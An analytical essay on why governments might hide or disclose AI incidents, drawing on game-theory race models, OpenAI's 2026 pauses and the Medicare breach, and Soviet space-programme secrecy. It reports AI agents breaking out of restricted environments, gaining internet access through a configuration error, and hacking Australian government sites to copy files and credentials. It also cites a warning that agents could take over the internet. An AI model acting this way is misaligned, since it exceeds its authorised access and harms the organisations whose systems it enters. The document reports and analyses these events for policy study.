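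Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. The United States pressed ahead partly because it was unsure how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Admitting an incident may therefore calm the race if it shows that a feared project is less advanced than its rivals believed, but may intensify it if it reveals that two countries are almost level.

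*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models a race between two states that can learn over time. The states start at different levels of knowledge, and each has some chance of moving up a level in every period. They then decide whether to build and use the technology immediately and, if so, whether to use the most powerful version they can make or a weaker one they understand better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. This danger disappears at the highest level of knowledge. The model assumes that both states consider a shared disaster worse than losing.

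In this model, whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on how hostile the two states are and how likely the laggard's technology is to work. If enmity is moderate, or the technology has little chance of working, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If the two are bitter enemies and the technology is fairly good, the laggard gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. An admission that makes a capable, hostile rival feel further behind is therefore risky, though the same admission might persuade a weak rival to stop trying. These inferences about admissions go a step beyond the model, because in it each state can already see the other's level of knowledge and has no secret to reveal.

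### When the news is about a shared danger

A rival can also learn from an accident how dangerous the technology is, and this may matter more to it than the state of the race. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states use it at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, a safer outcome becomes possible in which the laggard waits. Above about 20%, the leader can wait too. If the laggard then draws level, both use a less powerful version.

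Suppose both governments had put the danger at 15%, and an accident convinced both that it was really 22%. According to the model, they could both slow down without a treaty. If only the state that had the accident raised its estimate, it would want to be careful while its rival carried on, and the rival might win. The leading state therefore has a selfish reason to share the bad news.

With enmity at 0.6, however, the danger has to be greater before the states hold back. The example also describes the least dangerous outcome the model allows, and real governments may fail to reach it. If a government reports that it has fixed the fault, the overall danger may instead rise, because its rival may conclude that the technology is now safe enough to use. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety improvement until it reduces the risk substantially.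 In an incident, this is a better reason to delay sharing a partial fix than to hide the accident.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's experience between July and November 2026 comes closest to testing whether admitting an incident means losing a lead. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. The largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August.

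The company said it slowed down because of the break-in and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. That evidence could have warranted stricter controls even if no agent had escaped.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts thought the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it needs roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

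A rough calculation shows why a permanent cost can matter more than a pause. If every part of development needed 20% more computing power and the company bought no more chips, it could do only 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, of its former work. Over a year it would lose

12 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2) = 2 months.

This is an upper limit, because the monitoring covers only some of the work and OpenAI can buy more chips. But even a quarter of it would equal the two-week pause. The monitoring is meant to catch escaping agents, so a developer that had kept the break-in secret would have needed it just as much.

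A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, that OpenAI fixed them, and that training resumed on 1 October. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, affected software far beyond OpenAI. The pause therefore produced a warning useful to many other organisations, probably including some in China.

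Also in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A government that hid such a result from other states would still have to choose between delaying the model and releasing one that might disobey its users.

The delay was short. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as its new frontier model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and cost less than a third as much to run. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, although the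 Fable results leave out nine tasks. OpenAI cut its prices for outside developers by 20%. These figures come from the company selling the model, but they don't suggest that OpenAI had fallen out of the race.

OpenAI's business also seems to have grown. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from more than $40 billion in a mid-August report. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

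No American law forced the company to stop. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed what the Associated Press described as a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Australia's planned reporting law may inconvenience developers, but it wouldn't slow training the way a compulsory halt would.

Disclosure may still have done commercial harm. Revenue and investment might have grown faster if the incidents had stayed secret, and the release of new models could have hidden a loss of trust. It is also impossible to tell how long OpenAI would have paused if the public had known nothing, because the accident, the publicity and the finding about Astra came within a few weeks of one another. But the record does show that a developer could admit several serious failures, stop some of its training twice and release a stronger model before the end of the year.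 The hardest case for a government would be one in which its country's only leading developer had to stop for months, and that did not happen in 2026.

### Two weeks against a lead of four to seven months

How much a pause matters depends on the size of the lead. Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single index, has estimated that since 2023 Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the best American ones. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

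Two weeks is about 0.46 of a month. Set against a lead of seven months it is

0.46 ÷ 7 ≈ 7%,

and against a lead of four months it is about 12%. The September pause began after an incident on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, and so lasted at most eleven days. If both pauses had stopped all progress, they would have used up between 12% and 21% of the lead.

The true loss to the United States was probably smaller. The August pause stopped one kind of training on some of one company's models, while research continued elsewhere in the company and at its American competitors. In late September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58, on another combined index, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its newest model, then a leader among models whose weights anyone can download. This single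 comparison can't show whether the gap had narrowed since July, but it does show that the American lead didn't depend on OpenAI alone.

Both indexes measure how well models do on tests, not which country has more chips, which has put AI to better use in its economy or armed forces, or what either has built in secret. A government that cares mainly about a classified system can't learn from them how far a pause would set it back. The figures also apply to a race that continues indefinitely. If officials believed that the first country to reach some threshold would win for good, and that both countries were within weeks of it, they would not dismiss a loss of 7%.

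### Washington and Beijing on slowing down

The US and Chinese governments gave their views on slowing down in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its progress. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and wrote that any global slowdown would need China's cooperation. In the same essay he urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He thought a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger".

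Trump played down the calls for his administration to step in and said the United States was ahead. He kept to this position later that month, when he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up the incident channel. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would continue to compete but needed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

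Washington has refused limits on its developers but accepted, at least in principle, that it should tell Beijing about serious incidents. These positions are compatible as long as a warning doesn't create pressure for limits that the government can't resist. An official who expects such pressure may treat the president's reluctance to slow down as a reason not to warn Beijing.

Beijing objected that the call to slow down was aimed at China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook for holding China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a US think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing would obviously ask what Washington means by cooperation on the safety of frontier models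 while it denies China the chips to build them.

Beijing appears to see danger in AI despite the objection. China's minister of state security has called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report relaying Bloomberg, describes a government that imposes strict controls at home but is unwilling to accept outside limits on development. According to the report, Chinese leaders treat domestic security and international competition as separate matters. They could therefore order a developer to repair a dangerous system without wanting to tell Washington why. They might also fear that an admission would give Washington a new argument for restricting chips, which would hurt China for much longer than a two-week pause.

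### Whether a warning could slow the rival too

A credible warning may persuade a rival to slow down, because the rival's systems could fail in the same way. Frontier developers use similar methods, and their agents often run on the same common software, so an escape in one country suggests that laboratories in the other may be vulnerable. A rival that takes the evidence seriously may stop to check its sandboxes and so lose time too.

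The September exchange is weak evidence against this. Beijing rejected a general appeal from an American executive who wanted to preserve his country's lead, not a warning from a government that had just had an accident, had stopped its own training and was offering technical details that Chinese engineers could test. A rival would have good reason to suspect a trick if the sender demanded that only the rival slow down, or if the sender carried on as before. A pause sets back the sender's own work, which makes the warning easier to believe, provided the rival can confirm that the pause is real.

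The gain from warning a rival would depend on timing. Suppose the leading state is seven months ahead and must stop for two weeks to make repairs. If it says nothing, its rival continues and the lead shrinks to about six and a half months. If its warning prompts the rival to stop for two weeks too, the lead remains seven months. If the rival stops for only one week but learns enough from the warning to later save a week, the leader is no better off than if it had kept quiet.

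## Protecting national AI companies from foreign consequences

An AI incident can do a company serious harm abroad even if its home country keeps its lead in the AI race. Foreign prosecutors may charge the company, victims may sue it, and public agencies may stop buying from it. Its government might hide the incident to protect the company, especially if it is a national champion, a company whose success the government treats as a national interest. The company's expected losses then become part of *A*, what the state expects to lose by admitting the incident.

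### What a company stands to lose abroad

Many countries make it a crime to enter a computer system without permission, but legislators wrote these laws with human hackers in mind. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, explains that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did. A full account of the incident could help prove this, for example by revealing that staff had seen earlier warnings. A government that wants to protect a company might therefore give other states the network addresses and stolen passwords but leave out what the company knew beforehand.

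Civil claims usually need less proof than criminal charges, and governments can bring them too. The Canadian province of British Columbia recently sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the use of OpenAI's technology in connection with a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, according to *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* in Tom's Hardware.

A foreign government can also ban a company's products. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices as a security risk, without waiting for an incident. Governments are probably quicker to ban a rival's products than an ally's, but a company may have few customers to lose in a rival state. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Beijing could hardly punish them by closing its market. Protecting companies' sales is therefore a stronger reason for Washington to hide an incident from its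 allies than from Beijing, whereas fear of sabotage is mainly a reason to hide one from rivals.

For a company raising money, investors' reaction could cost more than any fine. If bad news took 1% off the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, the loss would be $14 billion. A company planning to sell shares to the public might have to postpone the sale. But US securities law requires such a company to tell investors about serious risks, and they can sue if it hides one. A government's silence towards other states doesn't remove that duty, so it would do little to protect a share sale unless the company was willing to mislead investors too.

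### Dependence on a few companies

A government has more reason to protect an AI company if it can't easily replace it. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts are small for these companies, but armed forces that have built a model into their work would suffer if losses abroad weakened its developer. Such losses would also reduce jobs and tax revenue in a country that relies on AI investment for economic growth. The government may also need the company's engineers to explain what the technology can do, so it has reason not to antagonise them.

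Foreign governments also depend on these companies, which may make them more lenient. The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney and that Australia has promoted itself as a prime location for more. A country that wants such investment is less likely to ban the company providing it. A government that stays silent to protect its national AI company may therefore be overestimating how harshly other states would punish the company.

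The company also controls most of the facts. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other incidents, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told Australian legislators that Anthropic had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts". Few governments could repeat such a search. A government that warns another state is therefore mostly relaying what the company has told it, and will unintentionally mislead that state if the company is wrong.

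A government can promise not to use information about an incident against the company so that the company reports it sooner. Australia has "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. If the home government of an AI developer made a similar promise, it would probably learn more, but it might no longer be able to share the details with a foreign prosecutor.

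### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how a company's delay affects a foreign state. Much of the chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age used to reconstruct the events day by day. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the documents in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

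In June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia that covers the national health insurance scheme. The model found a way to make the server run its commands without an account or password. It copied internal files and unpublished aggregate statistics and wrote files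 of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, Australian time, during the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company waited another four weeks before notifying Australia and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". In early September, about a week before the notice, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in California to discuss working together on AI. It isn't publicly known whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

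At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia checks the inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the email at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate and took the website offline.

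Officials still rated the impact as low. Gallagher's advisers received a briefing on 17 September. The next morning one of her staff read that OpenAI had published six other incidents and worried that the company might publish this one too before the government was ready. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to make nothing public "without mutual agreement". Even the government whose website the agent had entered wanted to control when the public found out. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only on 19 September.

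Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly, after speaking to Altman by phone.

| Period (Australian dates) | Length | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, a growing number of Australian officials |

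Australian ministers depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. Gallagher said the government hadn't been confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with the company on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and Services Australia gave its minister the same assurance eight days later. But on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and gave a fuller account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and extracts from it in IT-Online list credentials among what the model had retrieved.

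Marles was also too reassuring about three other websites the agents had visited. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him describing those visits as "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that one of its models had received operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics office, and that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system. It said agents had also tried and failed to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

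### Criminal liability and the new rules

Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and Albanese wanted this examined. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a taskforce to review the government's response. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked the taskforce to consider, among other things, what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient.

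OpenAI was not prosecuted. Government sources told the Australian broadcaster ABC early on that OpenAI was unlikely to have broken Australian law. The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary inquiry that it hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-assisted compilation of press reports.

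On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the full report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes the recommendations, shows that some are more tentative than the headlines suggested. The review recommends that the government "consider" compulsory reporting within a fixed time, explore protections for developers that come forward, and look at a new offence for a company whose model does harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Such an offence could mean prosecutors need not prove that the company intended or knew about the intrusion, the difficulty Hattie described.

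Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### Whether Washington knew

No public evidence shows that the US government knew of the breach before Australia did or influenced when or how OpenAI gave notice. The tabled correspondence up to 19 September, as Information Age describes it, includes no message from American officials. Trump's technology adviser learned of the Hugging Face break-in in July, but OpenAI didn't record the Australian one until August. OpenAI later alerted American agencies to activity on their own websites, but that doesn't show when anyone in the US government learned of the Medicare breach.

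This is no reason to suspect concealment. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion, so OpenAI could have handled the matter without consulting its government. The case is therefore evidence that a company was late in notifying a foreign state, not that a government protected it.

Albanese directed his public complaint at Altman. He would have had much more reason to complain to President Trump if American officials had known in August and said nothing. A government that keeps a company's secret can turn a dispute with the company into a dispute between states. *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* (Dar, 2026) reports that policy experts expected the breach to put pressure on relations between Australia and the United States, even without any known involvement by American officials.

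### The price of late notice

OpenAI's delay left the website open to attack for longer than necessary. Services Australia closed it 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and 29 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said in November that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about 10 hours. Nobody has reported another intruder using this flaw, but Australia could have closed it in August if OpenAI had told the government then.

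Despite the delay, the notice was inaccurate, and OpenAI had to correct what it had written about credentials. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI had since alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours.

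Late notice also became a large part of the political dispute. Albanese and Marles both described the damage as minor, but Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a public inbox as well as to the breach itself. In the terms used earlier, OpenAI incurred a substantial *L*, the extra penalty for having kept an incident quiet, on top of a modest *A*.

It is harder to say how large that penalty was. The company had to apologise publicly and send an executive to Sydney, but it isn't expected to face any legal penalty for the breach. The proposed reporting duty responds directly to the late notice, while the proposed offence targets the intrusion itself. The government was already working on AI standards and might have regulated the industry anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a reporting law, so they may not see it as much of a punishment.

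Australia's new law should make it more expensive for companies to report incidents late. The government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, and the regulator could penalise late reports more heavily. An American official deciding whether to keep a company's next incident from Australia would have to consider that silence might expose the company to a larger penalty than disclosure would.

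The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Australia also cited the breach to strengthen the case for joining more than 20 other countries in calling for controls on frontier AI models. A home government that opposes such controls has another reason to hide an incident, because other states can cite it to argue for rules that would bind all of its companies.

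### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

The US government's treatment of Boeing in 2019 is a useful comparison because the government defended the company's 737 MAX while other countries were banning it. Boeing was one of America's largest exporters and a major defence contractor. A 737 MAX operated by Lion Air had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both times, flight-control software known as MCAS had responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

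China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. The same day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told foreign regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. On 12 March, Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore suspended its flights, while Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called Trump to assure him that it was safe. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded it on 13 March, hours after Canada did, citing wreckage from the crash site and new satellite data that suggested a link between the two accidents.

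The FAA said it had waited for data, and the timing of its reversal is consistent with that. But after the first crash, its own analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the public didn't learn of this estimate until a congressional hearing in December 2019. Muilenburg's call shows that Boeing had access to the president, but it doesn't show that the call delayed the grounding.

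The FAA also relied on Boeing for information. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and in a 2021 settlement it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software. The FAA had therefore been vouching for an aircraft it didn't fully understand.

Foreign regulators became less willing to trust American assurances. The European Union's regulator did its own review instead of accepting the FAA's November 2020 decision to clear the aircraft. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, though trade tensions may have contributed to the wait. Most of the damage to trust probably came from the crashes and the faulty certification, and only a small part from the FAA grounding the aircraft two days after China did.

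The US government could defend the 737 MAX but couldn't hide its crashes, and foreign regulators could ground the plane at their own airports without American help. They can't do the same to an AI model running in an American data centre. A ban on OpenAI's products wouldn't have stopped the Medicare agent, which ran on a model that was never on sale in Australia. Foreign governments need a warning more than they did in 2019, and a government that wants to protect an AI company could keep them uninformed for much longer than three days.

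### Why a government might expose its own company

A government with several successful AI companies may disclose one company's incident to protect the others. Foreign customers who know which company failed and why can keep trusting the rest, but if they discover that the government hid the failure, they may wonder what else it is hiding. Anthropic tried to distinguish itself from OpenAI in this way when Orr told the Australian inquiry about Anthropic's search for intrusions into Australian government websites: "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked."

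Suppose a country has five AI companies, each of which sells $10 billion a year abroad. If the government discloses an incident at one of them promptly, that company loses 20% of its foreign sales, or $2 billion. If the government stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, the company loses 30% and the other four lose 10% each, for a total of

3 + 4 × 1 = $7 billion.

If only sales matter, silence is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is below 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%. If the country had only the company at fault, the total would be $3 billion and the threshold would rise to 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. These figures are invented, but they show why a government has a stronger reason to stay silent when it has one major AI company than when it has several competing ones.

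A government might also want foreign pressure on a company that it can't control. American officials who lacked the legal power to make a developer improve its security could tell an ally about an incident and let the ally's regulator demand the changes. No government is publicly known to have done this to one of its own AI companies. But governments sometimes put control over a company before its commercial success. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth more than $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin.

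## National prestige and the hiding of failures in technology races

A government may hide an AI incident that doesn't hurt its companies' business abroad, because the failure would make the country look incompetent. A country's prestige is how capable and well governed foreigners and its own citizens believe it to be. It depends only on these beliefs, whereas military and commercial advantage also depend on things a country has, such as missiles or customers. If a rocket explodes, the country loses the rocket whether or not anyone hears about it, but it loses prestige only if people find out. Lost prestige therefore counts entirely toward *A*, the harm a government suffers by admitting an incident.

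The motives for hiding failures overlap. If a country looks technologically backward, allies may drift away and rivals may doubt that its weapons work, so it is seldom clear from a single cover-up what officials were protecting. The space race offers better evidence than most cases because both the Soviet Union and the United States had many failures, and the Soviets hid nearly all of theirs while the Americans often failed in public.

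### When a technology has to prove a political system

Siddiqi (2011), in *Cosmic Contradictions*, a study of secrecy in the Soviet space programme, describes how officials repeatedly connected triumphs in space with the power of socialism. This made failure more damaging, because a failed launch then suggested that socialism didn't work, and the government could no longer blame only its engineers.

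Soviet censors wanted to show that the party and the government controlled technology and nature, and that nothing in Soviet society happened by accident. They let nobody announce launches that failed to reach orbit. When a mission ended early, the news agency TASS claimed that it had lasted as long as planned. In 1965 the automatic system for pointing the Voskhod 2 spacecraft failed before its return, and the crew landed nearly 400 kilometres off course and spent two nights in the snow. The cosmonauts rehearsed answers to sixty questions before they met the press. One of them, Pavel Belyayev, said they had been "delighted" by the failure because it let them steer by hand.

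Prestige influenced decisions about the Soviet space programme as well as reports of it. *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy 1953-1970* describes crewed spaceflight as "essentially a political programme", which a handful of party leaders controlled for their own aims at home and abroad. The designer Vasily Mishin, quoted in a history published by NASA, recalled that in 1965 the government turned against a project to fly cosmonauts around the moon when it became clear that the bureau in charge couldn't ensure first place for the country.

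### Four kinds of failure that Moscow hid

| Failure | Moscow's account at the time | What outsiders learned | Soviet admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-pad explosion, October 1960 | Marshal Nedelin died in an air crash | Press report of a rocket explosion, December 1960 | 1989 |
| Death of the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko, March 1961 | None | Émigré accounts, 1982 and 1984 | 1986 |
| Planetary probes stranded in Earth orbit, 1960s and early 1970s | Neutral "Kosmos" names | Western trackers could often guess the purpose soon after launch | Piecemeal, mostly from the late 1980s |
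| Four failed launches of the N1 moon rocket, 1969 to 1972 | None | US satellites photographed the rocket and its launch site | 1989 |

On 24 October 1960, the R-16, a new Soviet intercontinental missile, exploded on the pad when its second-stage engine fired. Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet rocket forces, had wanted to launch it before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November, and scores of people were working near the fuelled missile. A state commission later counted 78 dead. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the official communiqué named no victim except Nedelin.

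American missiles exploded too. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* describes the loss of a Titan I in California that December. Nobody was hurt, because the US Air Force limited who could be near a fuelled rocket. Losing a missile was therefore not unusual for either country. The Soviet death toll was much more embarrassing than the lost missile, because it revealed how lax Soviet safety standards were.

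Bondarenko, who was 24, was training in a sealed, oxygen-rich chamber when he threw away an alcohol-soaked piece of cotton wool, which landed on a hot plate and caught fire. Oberg (1988) writes in *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* that the doctor on duty couldn't open the hatch until the pressure had fallen, which took at least several minutes. Bondarenko died of his burns less than three weeks before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. A top-secret order provided for his family, but no Soviet book or magazine identified him as a cosmonaut before 1986.

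In January 1967, a fire in an oxygen-filled Apollo capsule killed three American astronauts. American scientists had already published work on this danger, so a Soviet warning might not have saved them. But by staying silent, the Soviet government kept the only other country training people for spaceflight from learning about a recent and very similar death.

The failed probes were harder to conceal because foreign radar could see them. A probe bound for Venus or Mars first entered a low orbit around the Earth, and it stayed there if its engine then failed to send it onwards. Moscow gave such probes a number in the Kosmos series, which it also used for scientific and military satellites. Kosmos 482, for instance, was a Venus probe launched in March 1972, four days after its twin. The twin reached Venus, and its name, Venera 8, disclosed its destination.

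The N1 was a Soviet rocket meant to carry cosmonauts to the moon. The first one failed in February 1969. A second fell back and wrecked its launch pad on 3 July, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. When the cosmonaut Vladimir Shatalov visited Japan between the two failures, journalists asked him why the Soviet programme was doing so badly. Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, complained in his diary that "we cannot tell the truth openly about our failures and mistakes".

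### Prestige or military secrecy

These cover-ups are weaker evidence than they seem that prestige motivated Soviet secrecy, because the same organisations built spacecraft and missiles. Until the mid-1960s, the bureau that launched Sputnik and Gagarin mainly developed missiles. Siddiqi calls this military setting "undoubtedly the most critical factor" in the secrecy. He also lists concern for the national reputation, the wish to show a country without dissent, the protection of Soviet claims to inventions, and a self-perpetuating tradition of censorship. The journalist Yaroslav Golovanov joked that the Soviet Union first kept secrets to avoid being overtaken, and later to hide that it had been.

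The Soviet decision to hide how Nedelin died fits the military explanation well. In 1965 CIA analysts estimated that the Soviets had needed four or six months to fix the fault, if the missile that exploded was of a type tested in early 1961. An honest announcement in 1960 would have revealed to Washington that a new weapon had problems when Moscow had few missiles that could reach the United States.

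Security is a weaker explanation for secrecy once the rival already knows what happened. By 1965 the CIA had pieced together most of what happened in the Nedelin disaster from evidence such as the failed launch attempts and a burst of flights to the missile factory, and a footnote in its report correctly identified the missile. The Soviet government stayed silent for another 24 years. It also claimed for more than two decades that its rockets took off from the town of Baikonur, 300 kilometres from the real site, although Western observers knew the true location in the 1960s. Siddiqi infers that this claim was meant more for Soviet citizens than for the West, because citizens were supposed to believe that their space programme was purely civilian.

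But long silences can also come from timid officials. Yuri Mozzhorin, who vetted everything the Soviet press published about space, nearly lost his job in 1967 for approving an article that mentioned that military officers ran the launch facilities, and several people received reprimands. When in doubt, his staff usually withheld even information that seemed harmless, because they could get into trouble for releasing a fact but rarely for suppressing one. Moscow also couldn't be sure how much the CIA knew, and an official admission would have removed any doubt the CIA still had.

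Governments also keep secrets for reasons other than prestige. The Soviet Union kept its successful 1949 atomic test secret, although announcing it would have brought prestige. The United States accepted public failures while hiding a programme's military purpose. From 1959 it launched the first Corona spy satellites under the name Discoverer and described them as scientific and engineering missions. About a dozen of these flights failed to return any film before one succeeded in August 1960. The government could have kept the launches quieter, but it let the public see the failures and kept the military purpose secret until 1995.

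The Soviet planetary probes are the best evidence that prestige is a motive for hiding failures, separate from military secrecy. Their rockets came from military designs, but a failed trip to Venus revealed little about Soviet missiles that the successful trips hadn't. Moscow publicised the successes and disguised the failures, so its reason for hiding the failures was mainly embarrassment.

Even then, Moscow hid failures only when it thought it could. It announced the deaths of Vladimir Komarov, who died on landing in April 1967, and of three more cosmonauts, who died returning from orbit in 1971, and held state funerals for them, because it had already told the world about their flights. Before Gagarin's flight, officials had given broadcasters and TASS three sealed envelopes, one containing a text to use if he died. Bondarenko's death was much easier to hide because the public had never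 heard of him.

### What public failure cost the United States

On 6 December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the United States tried to launch its first satellite on a Vanguard rocket. Reporters knew the launch was coming, and cameras filmed the rocket as it rose about a metre, fell back and exploded. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". Soviet delegates at the United Nations reportedly asked the Americans whether they wanted the technical aid that Moscow offered to developing countries.

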